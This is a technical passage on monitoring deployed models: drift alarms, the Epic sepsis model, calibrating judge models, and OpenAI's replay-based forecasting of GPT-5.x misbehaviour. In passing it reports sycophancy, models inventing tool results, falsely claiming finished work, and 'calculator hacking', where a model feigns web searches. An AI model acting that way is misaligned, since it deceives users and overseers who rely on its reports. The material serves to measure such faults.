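Repeating tests over time causes the same problem. A team with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent. For large sets of monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest procedures such as SAFFRON, which controls the share of alarms that are false across a continuing stream of tests. But even a perfect correction would not remove alarms about shifts that are real but harmless.

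### D3M: an alarm based on disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to build an alarm that goes off only when a shift harms predictions. Their method, D3M, relies on the fact that training data settles some cases more firmly than others. On a typical claim, any classifier that fits the old data well will give much the same answer. On an unfamiliar claim, equally good classifiers may give different answers, so the deployed one is more likely to be wrong. D3M has three steps, shown here for batches of 50 claims:

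1. **Train.** The classifier's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. Its normal prediction averages over that range.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes 50 old claims that the classifier did not train on. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores, measures how often each set disagrees with the normal predictions, and keeps the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches of old claims, which shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
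3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the highest disagreement rate for 50 new claims in the same way. It raises an alarm if that rate reaches the top 10% of the 1,000 earlier ones.

The quantity that D3M compares is therefore

φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

where m is the number of claims in the batch, ȳᵢ is the normal prediction for claim *i*, and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction for it in alternative set *k*. No labels enter the formula, and after calibration the shop doesn't need the training data either.

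Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where a known shift makes models worse. The table shows the share of batches for which D3M and Detectron, an older disagreement method, raised an alarm. Detectron needs the training data and has to fine-tune a model during monitoring.

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% | 82% |
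| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

D3M needs at least 100 cases to be reliable, and its results on small batches vary widely between runs. On the heart data with 50 cases, a test that only checks whether old and new data can be told apart scored 98%, better than either method. This is unsurprising because every shift in the comparison is harmful.

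The case for D3M therefore depends on how it handles harmless shifts. In one test, models predicted death within 14 days from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy when patients over 85 were added to the test data, and both D3M and the other methods raised the alarm.

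These detection rates are probably too high. The team counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until it had ten such runs. It also chose settings that gave high detection on each dataset, which an organization can't do for a shift it hasn't seen yet.

The mathematical guarantee has a more serious limit for fraud, because it assumes there is no concept drift. If fraudsters copy ordinary small claims, all the plausible classifiers will wrongly agree that the claims are honest. The theory also includes a case where more data does not help. If the original classifier is poor, the alternatives can disagree with it as much on old cases as on new ones, and D3M then detects real deterioration hardly more often than chance.

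### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Detecting concept drift takes at least some current labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by using a second model to predict the missing labels and a few true labels to correct its predictions (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*).

Suppose that a slower, more accurate fraud model guesses the labels of 1,000 recent claims, and by those guesses the classifier was wrong on 3% of them. Staff also investigate 100 other claims chosen at random. On these, the guessed labels give an error rate of 2%, but the true rate is 5%. The guesses made the classifier look three percentage points too good, so the shop adds three points to the first figure and gets 6%. In general:

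estimated error = η × G + (T − η × H)

G is the error rate on the large group measured with guessed labels, T is the true error rate on the investigated group, and H is the investigated group's error rate measured with guessed labels. The number η is the weight given to the guesses, which was 1 in the example. The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because G and H contain the same bias and it cancels out. Good guesses reduce the estimate's random variation, and the method lowers η when past data shows that the guesses are poor. The same correction works when a judge model supplies the guesses.

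The monitor then averages the estimates over all periods since monitoring began. It calculates a lower bound for this running error rate and an upper bound for the error rate in the baseline period. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on running error > upper bound on baseline error + tolerance

An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong each time the shop calculates it, so weekly checks would eventually produce a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues use a wider bound, designed to hold at every check at once with probability at least 1 − δ_T. The baseline bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S. If both hold, an alarm can occur only if the true running error has exceeded the baseline by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. In most of the experiments this limit was 25%, which is high for a system that pages someone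 at night.

The team tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. In the other, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200 onwards.

| Experiment | Error passes the limit | Alarm with labels and guesses | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
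| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A method that used no current labels failed to raise an alarm in the image experiment. The guesses helped modestly, shortening the delay by about a fifth for images and an eighth for questions. Better guesses shortened it more. In the question experiment, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five guessing models and at step 450 with the strongest.

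The running average adds its own delay. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 2% for two years and then jumps to 6%, and the shop tolerates a rise of two points. Even with perfect information, the average would take another two years to reach the 4% limit. The shop could restart the average every quarter, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

The method also needs a random sample of true labels from every period, and the labels that reach the shop on their own aren't a random sample. If the shop waits 90 days for complete labels, the monitor runs 90 days late. If it uses the labels that arrive early, or leaves out refused claims, the correction is biased and the guarantee no longer applies. The shop would have to pay staff to investigate a few randomly chosen claims each day, including ones the classifier refused, and the investigators may also miss some frauds.

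### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released a model that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this first version on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers checked whether patients who met their definition of sepsis had reached an alert score of 6 beforehand.

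| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis occurred | 2,552 (7% of all stays) |
| Model gave an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Model missed the sepsis | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Model gave an alert before the sepsis | 843 (12% of stays with alerts) |

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model flagged only 183 cases of sepsis in which staff had not given antibiotics in time.

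Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about labels. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise guide to when sepsis began.

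The study measured the model's accuracy, rather than any decline in it. A drift test might have found nothing, because a model that performs poorly from the first day has a poor baseline. Results also varied elsewhere, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from University of Michigan IHPI, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. To learn how well the model worked on its own patients, a hospital had to collect labels for them.

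In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

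Even these figures may overstate the new model's performance. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If their cases count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

The model could also affect the labels used to evaluate it. The definition of sepsis required staff to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated counted as not having sepsis. An alert could also prompt the orders that later made the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis at the four health systems did not change noticeably after they introduced the model.

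## Measuring the quality of language-model outputs

Most of the refund classifier's predictions eventually get labels, though late, but the refund assistant's replies never do. If a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp, "30 days from delivery", "until 14 June" and "you still have two weeks" may all be right, so the shop can't check the reply against one stored answer. Later events may not show whether the reply was right either, because a customer who reads the wrong deadline may keep the lamp.

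In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) discuss their work at Meta, where agents answer on behalf of many businesses. A grader needs the facts of the particular business, because a promise to deliver in three days can be correct for one merchant and made up for another.

The shop can draw on four sources of evidence.

| Evidence | Cost | Coverage | Main bias |
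|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code | Almost nothing per reply | Every reply, but only faults that somebody anticipated | Misses the same fault in other words |
| User feedback | Almost nothing | Often less than a few percent of conversations | Unhappy customers respond more, and pleasing replies score well |
| Human review | Minutes per reply | A sample, perhaps a few hundred a week | Reviewers overlook errors and differ in strictness |
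| Judge model | Around a cent per reply, or less | Every reply, if the shop wants | Repeats the same mistakes, so a larger sample doesn't average them out |

### Rules, ratings and reviewers

Code is good at checking things that have an exact form, such as a broken link, or a deadline of "14 days" when the policy allows 30. But a check for "14 days" would miss "two weeks" and would wrongly flag a reply about a supplier's warranty of 14 days. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people building checks for a language model's output generally preferred code for formats, counts and specific phrases, and judge models for vaguer criteria.

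Customer ratings are easy to collect but can badly misrepresent the quality of an assistant's replies. Suppose a shop's assistant gives 1,000 replies, 900 of them good, and that 1% of customers with a good reply leave a rating, compared with 10% of those with a bad one. The shop gets nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down, a score of 47% for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a real deployment with a raw score of 34% and an estimated true quality of 83%.

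One attempted correction for such scores is to group conversations by topic, estimate quality within each topic, and weight the topics by their share of all traffic. This doesn't correct for unhappy customers responding more often within a topic, so the method also needs a rough estimate of how much more often they respond. In simulations, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points with that estimate, and to between 22 and 33 points without it. Even the smaller error is too large for the shop, which wants to detect a fall from 97% to 94%.

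Users also rate answers for reasons other than correctness. A customer may give a thumbs down when the assistant correctly refuses a request. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in production, found that users often rated the final answer but not an early clarifying question. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A team that optimises for such ratings may get a sycophantic model, as OpenAI did in 2025.

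*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, even where the transcript suggested they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower where users had acted on Claude's advice, often with signs of regret. Customers can't lower a rating because of an error they haven't noticed, so the shop should use ratings to find conversations worth reading, not to estimate how many replies are wrong.

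Human reviewers can look up the policy and the order, but they make mistakes too. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared human annotators and a judge model with an expert auditor on 522 summaries of support cases. The judge did better than the annotators on almost every measure, even though each human verdict was the majority vote of three annotators, and it worked about 15 times faster. The task favoured the judge because everything it needed to check a summary was in the conversation.

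### Writing the criterion and grading a calibration set

A judge model receives the customer's question, the reply, the relevant policy and a criterion, and returns a verdict. To get a trustworthy number from these verdicts, the shop must write the criterion, have people grade a calibration set, and measure the judge's errors on that set. It must then use those errors to correct the judge's overall rate, report the result with an interval, and repeat the calibration when something changes.

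A shop might judge its assistant's replies by this criterion: "A reply is wrong if it contradicts the refund policy in force that day, or omits a condition that changes what the customer should do." A yes-or-no question is easier to calibrate than a score out of ten. Tone or privacy would need separate questions. Luo and Gao use a separate judge for each kind of fault and combine the verdicts with fixed rules. All the judges use facts from one versioned store, so two judges can't grade the same conversation against different price lists. Luo and Gao also distinguish replies that were wrong even though the assistant had good information from replies that failed because the business never supplied the information. The shop would fix the first kind by changing the assistant and the second by adding the missing information to its policy documents.

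People usually revise their criteria once they start grading real replies. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine participants graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, and later decided it was enough if most were. The paper named this "criteria drift". The study was small and used an early tool, but criteria drift can affect calibration, because grades from the first hour may follow a different standard from grades in the third. The shop can let staff grade 50 replies, settle the wording of the criteria, and then start the calibration set afresh. Two people should grade each reply independently and discuss their disagreements, which often expose a gap in the wording.

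*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a company that used a judge built on GPT-4o-mini to check database queries, although nobody had measured the judge's agreement with people. When the team measured it on 234 cases, drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged, Cohen's kappa was 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge had rejected 77% of the good queries, mostly because it treated only the codes A to D as valid. It marked queries wrong when their results included unfamiliar but legitimate codes such as "E" and "z", which nobody had asked to exclude.

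Four rewritten prompts cut the share of good queries rejected from 77% to between 4% and 11%, but raised the share of bad queries accepted from 14% to between 58% and 74%. Replacing the model with Qwen3.6-27B worked better, raising kappa to 0.72.

The audit also shows why the calibration set should be a random sample. On 200 randomly chosen cases, the original judge's kappa was 0.42, which is mediocre but well above chance. If the shop grades extra flagged replies, it has to weight them as it did the large refunds.

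### Correcting the judge's rate

The calibration set gives two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Suppose the refund assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 8% of all replies. The calculation that turned the share of claims flagged into a share of fraud also gives the true share of wrong replies:

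w = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

Here f is the share of replies flagged, s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity, and w is the true share of wrong replies. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to correct the results of disease screening tests.

The true error rate is half the raw one. In 1,000 replies, the numbers work out like this:

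| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Good replies | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 80 flags, 48 (60%) are false. The judge correctly passes 95% of good replies, but there are 24 times as many good replies as wrong ones, so the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the wrong replies it catches. It would flag 5% of even a perfect assistant's replies.

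The denominator, s + c − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Luo and Gao prefer it to other measures of a judge because it also shows how much of a real change will appear on the dashboard. With a J of 0.75, a rise in wrong replies from 4% to 8% raises the flagged share from 8% to only 11%.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the true specificity were 93%, the same 8% of flags would mean that 1.4% of replies were wrong. If it were 97%, the answer would be 6.5%. The shop therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one. Leaving out its small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin is

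± 1.96 × √[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − w)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + w² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

where n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and wrong replies in the calibration set. If staff grade 200 random replies and find 192 good and 8 wrong, and the judge grades 10,000 others, the margin is 4.3 points. The shop can say only that between 0% and about 8% of replies are wrong. Having the judge grade a million replies would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200.

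Without the judge, the shop could have counted the 8 wrong replies among the 200, which also gives 4%, with a margin of error of only 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues found that the corrected judge is most likely to do better than human grading alone when about half of the answers are wrong, and unlikely to when errors are rare. By their formula for large calibration sets, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity cannot do better at any error rate unless both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

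### Prediction-powered estimation

The shop can get more out of the same 200 grades with the method that Zhang, Cai and colleagues used to monitor classifiers. Rearranged for graded text, their prediction-powered estimator is

w = h + λ × (f − g)

where h is the share of the calibration set that people graded as wrong, g is the share of the calibration set that the judge flagged, f is the share it flagged in the rest of the traffic, and λ is the weight given to the judge. Suppose people find that 5% of the 200 replies are wrong, while the judge flags 9% of them and 8% of the other traffic. With λ at 0.38, the estimate is 5% + 0.38 × (8% − 9%), or 4.6%.

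The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes random variation in the estimate, about 0.38 for this judge. The table compares the methods for a true error rate of 4%, with 200 human grades and 10,000 replies that only the judge graded. The margins are approximate because the calibration set contains so few wrong replies.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±2.7 points |
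| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.38 (PPI++) | ±2.3 points |

PPI++ is the only one that improves on human grades alone, and by about as much as 80 more human grades would.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples the prediction-powered estimator varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for any imperfect judge that beats guessing, provided the calibration set is a random sample of the same traffic. They tested both methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to predict the choices and 10% of the human votes for calibration.

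The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula applied to the 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so using these judges saved little if any human work.

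Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a larger benefit from using an LLM judge to measure the quality of search results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries to 30 human-graded queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 more human-graded queries would have. The verdicts cost $946, but 3,000 verdicts would have worked nearly as well. With 100 human labels and 8,400 judge verdicts, the method correctly ranked three versions of a production search system, and a live test on customers confirmed the order. Without correction, the judge's scores for all three versions were too high to tell them apart.

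Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI++ when the calibration set is old. Suppose the shop calibrated its judge in March, when 4% of replies were wrong, and by June 12% are wrong. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, it now flags 14% of replies. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 12%, which matches the true rate. PPI++ with the March grades gives 4% + 0.38 × (14% − 8%), or 6.3%, and misses most of the increase. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The shop should therefore use PPI++ if it can grade a fresh random sample each time, and Rogan–Gladen if it can't but has good reason to think the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

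### When the calibration stops fitting

That last condition often fails when the shop changes the assistant's model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, showed it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one calibration for both models increased the error, showing Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind).

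The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), so a shared correction could not suit both. PPI++ with a separate calibration set for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models. This check does not catch every error. On maths questions, J did not differ clearly between the models, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap where there was almost none.

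A new version of the judge also needs a new calibration. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of old and new judges on research proposals and found that the newer judges were not consistently stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group chosen by version 3.1 changed. A basic software check would have found nothing wrong, since every response had the right format and the written reasons were specific to each proposal.

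Before a new judge grades anything important, Zhang and Yang suggest testing it with about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases. If nearly all the scores are the same, the team should not use the judge. If the ranking of cases has changed, the team has to rescore old cases with the new judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, a new correction is enough. The test has to use the kind of material the team grades, because a judge's performance can depend on the material. Mistral-Small 3.2's scores, for example, still separated good from bad when it graded code reviews.

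Traffic can change while both models stay the same, and a judge that does well on questions about deadlines may do badly on new questions about damaged furniture. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple correction for each measure worked well for retail conversations, but that calibration depended on the domain. Safety verdicts were among those that differed most from people's, so the paper recommends human review for them.

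Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied judges that give a probability that an answer is correct. In 1,176 trials, they fitted a correction to those probabilities on one kind of task and applied it to another. That correction had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for one fitted to just 16 labels from the new task. Most of the judges were small models and the test sets were tiny, so the exact figures may not carry over to the shop. But the paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on new traffic using only old labels and unlabelled new cases.

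Luo and Gao advise remeasuring the judge's errors after any change to the product, the traffic, the grading guidelines, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. Some of these changes are hard to notice, so the shop could also have staff grade 20 random replies every week. The shop can't conclude much from one week's grades, but after ten weeks it will have 200 recent ones.

### What a calibrated judge still misses

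Suppose the assistant tells a customer that her parcel arrived on 3 May and the deadline has passed, but the carrier's records show that it arrived on 13 May. The reply applies the policy correctly to the wrong date, so a judge that has only the conversation and the policy will pass it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared a judge built on GPT-5.5 with support staff who could check live company data and customer records. The judge caught 74% of the errors that staff had marked, and 83% of its flags matched theirs. Part of the disagreement arose because staff had missed some confirmed violations.

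The human graders' access to records therefore matters as much as the judge's. If the graders check the carrier's records, they will count the wrong date as an error the judge missed. The judge's measured sensitivity will fall, and the corrected rate will include such errors, though the shop still won't know which other replies contain them. If the graders read only the conversation, they will pass the reply too, and the judge will appear more accurate than it is. Giving the judge access to the order records would help, but its verdicts would then depend on those records being right. Checking whether an agent's actions produced the right result is a separate task that requires examining the whole run.

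A judge also won't reliably apply a standard that nobody has written down. Staff may know that the assistant shouldn't suggest a gift card to someone returning a present after a bereavement. But the written criterion covers only policy errors, so the judge and the graders who follow it will both mark the reply as good, and their agreement won't reveal the gap. To find such gaps, the shop can occasionally ask reviewers whether they would have been happy to send the reply themselves.

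The judge may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

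Adding a second judge helps less than it might seem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated grader. Liu and colleagues found that pairing their weak judge with a stronger one made the results worse, because when the two disagreed, the stronger one was right in 142 of 154 cases. They had more success with three strong judges, accepting a verdict only when all three agreed and sending the other 10% of cases to people. But if all three make the same error, nobody will review the case.

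A calibration that was accurate at first can also become inaccurate if the judge shares some of the model's errors. Of the 40 wrong replies in the worked example, the judge flags 32 and misses 8. Suppose the shop studies the flagged replies and fixes every fault it finds, but the 8 missed errors remain because they come from a misreading of the policy that the judge shares. The judge now flags 5% of replies, and all the flagged replies are correct. Adjusting that 5% with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an error rate of zero, although 8 in every 1,000 replies are still wrong.

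## Testing a new version on past production conversations

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund assistant to a newer language model. A calibrated judge can estimate how often the current version gives wrong replies, but the new version hasn't answered any customers yet. Replay gives it realistic questions to answer. The shop takes last month's conversations, cuts each one off after a customer message, has the new version write the next reply, and grades that reply without showing it to any customer.

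The shop has to cut the conversation there because everything afterwards depends on the old version's reply. If the old assistant wrote "you have 30 days" and the customer answered "thanks, I'll post it tomorrow", her answer makes no sense after a new reply that asks for her order number. The part before the cut, called the prefix, stays unchanged, including any earlier replies from the old version.

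A random sample of past conversations reflects what customers actually ask, unlike a hand-written test set. The shop can therefore use the share of bad replies in replay to forecast the share after release, and check that forecast later.

### The five steps of deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried this on its own releases under the name deployment simulation, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

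1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
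5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model.

In the last step, the team checks whether real traffic contains an important misbehaviour missing from the list, whether the rate of each listed misbehaviour rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual rates.

Replay covers only one reply at a time. If the new assistant asks for an order number where the old one quoted a deadline, the shop can grade the question but not the conversation that would have followed. Replay therefore misses mistakes that build up over several of the new version's replies. OpenAI tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates, though it describes those experiments as preliminary.

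The last step also compares one set of grader verdicts with another. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate. As with the refund assistant's judge, false alarms can outnumber real faults. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000 to both figures, which is more than the graders found in total for five of the 20 behaviours in OpenAI's study.

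### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

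The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any team member looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's curated set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

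| Test | Replay | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times (13 cases) | 12 right | Curated prompts: 7 right |
| Direction of change, all cases with curated prompts (27) | 20 right | Curated prompts: 16 right |
| GPT-5.4 rates, behaviours with curated prompts (9) | Better on 6 | Curated prompts: better on 3 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, all behaviours (20) | Better on 11 | No change: better on 9 |

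The first row is replay's best result, but it rests on few cases. The two methods differed on only five of the 13, and replay was right each time. If they were equally good, one or the other would be right on all five about once in 16 times. Three of the five cases concerned support for extremism. No model had failed any of the curated prompts on that subject, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Also, nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective forecasts.

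The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. On average across the 20 behaviours, replay scored slightly worse than assuming no change. It scored better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This is somewhat encouraging, because large changes matter most for a release decision. But the comparison on those 11 behaviours favours replay, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

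OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 overall, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

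Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step 3 works. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running the audit on replayed conversations. Finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others the audit would catch. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times in that model's 700,000 conversations, and the team assumed, without testing this, that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least 10 times.

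OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so those need other methods. The shop's replays would measure only behaviours that are much more common than that. In 10,000 replayed conversations, the shop would expect only three or four cases of something as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking.

### Separating replay faults from changes in use

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people's new conversations differ from their old ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations. Write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) for the real rate:

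- r(5.4 → 5.4) against r(5.4) shows the error from the replay conditions.
- r(5.4 → 5.2) against r(5.4 → 5.4) shows the error from using old conversations.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product. It has since fixed this.

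The shop can run the same check before it has a new version, by replaying the current assistant on its own conversations. Suppose 4% of the assistant's real replies are wrong, but 5% are wrong in replay, perhaps because the replay retrieves today's policy documents instead of last month's. The new version then gets 7.5% wrong in replay, which is 1.5 times the current version's replay error rate. If replay raises both versions' error rates in the same proportion, the new version should get 6% of real replies wrong (4% × 1.5). Comparing its 7.5% in replay with the current version's 4% in production would make it look almost twice as bad.

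In its July 2026 system card, a safety report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared replays of past conversations using GPT-5.6 with replays using GPT-5.5. It forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what users or developers intend.

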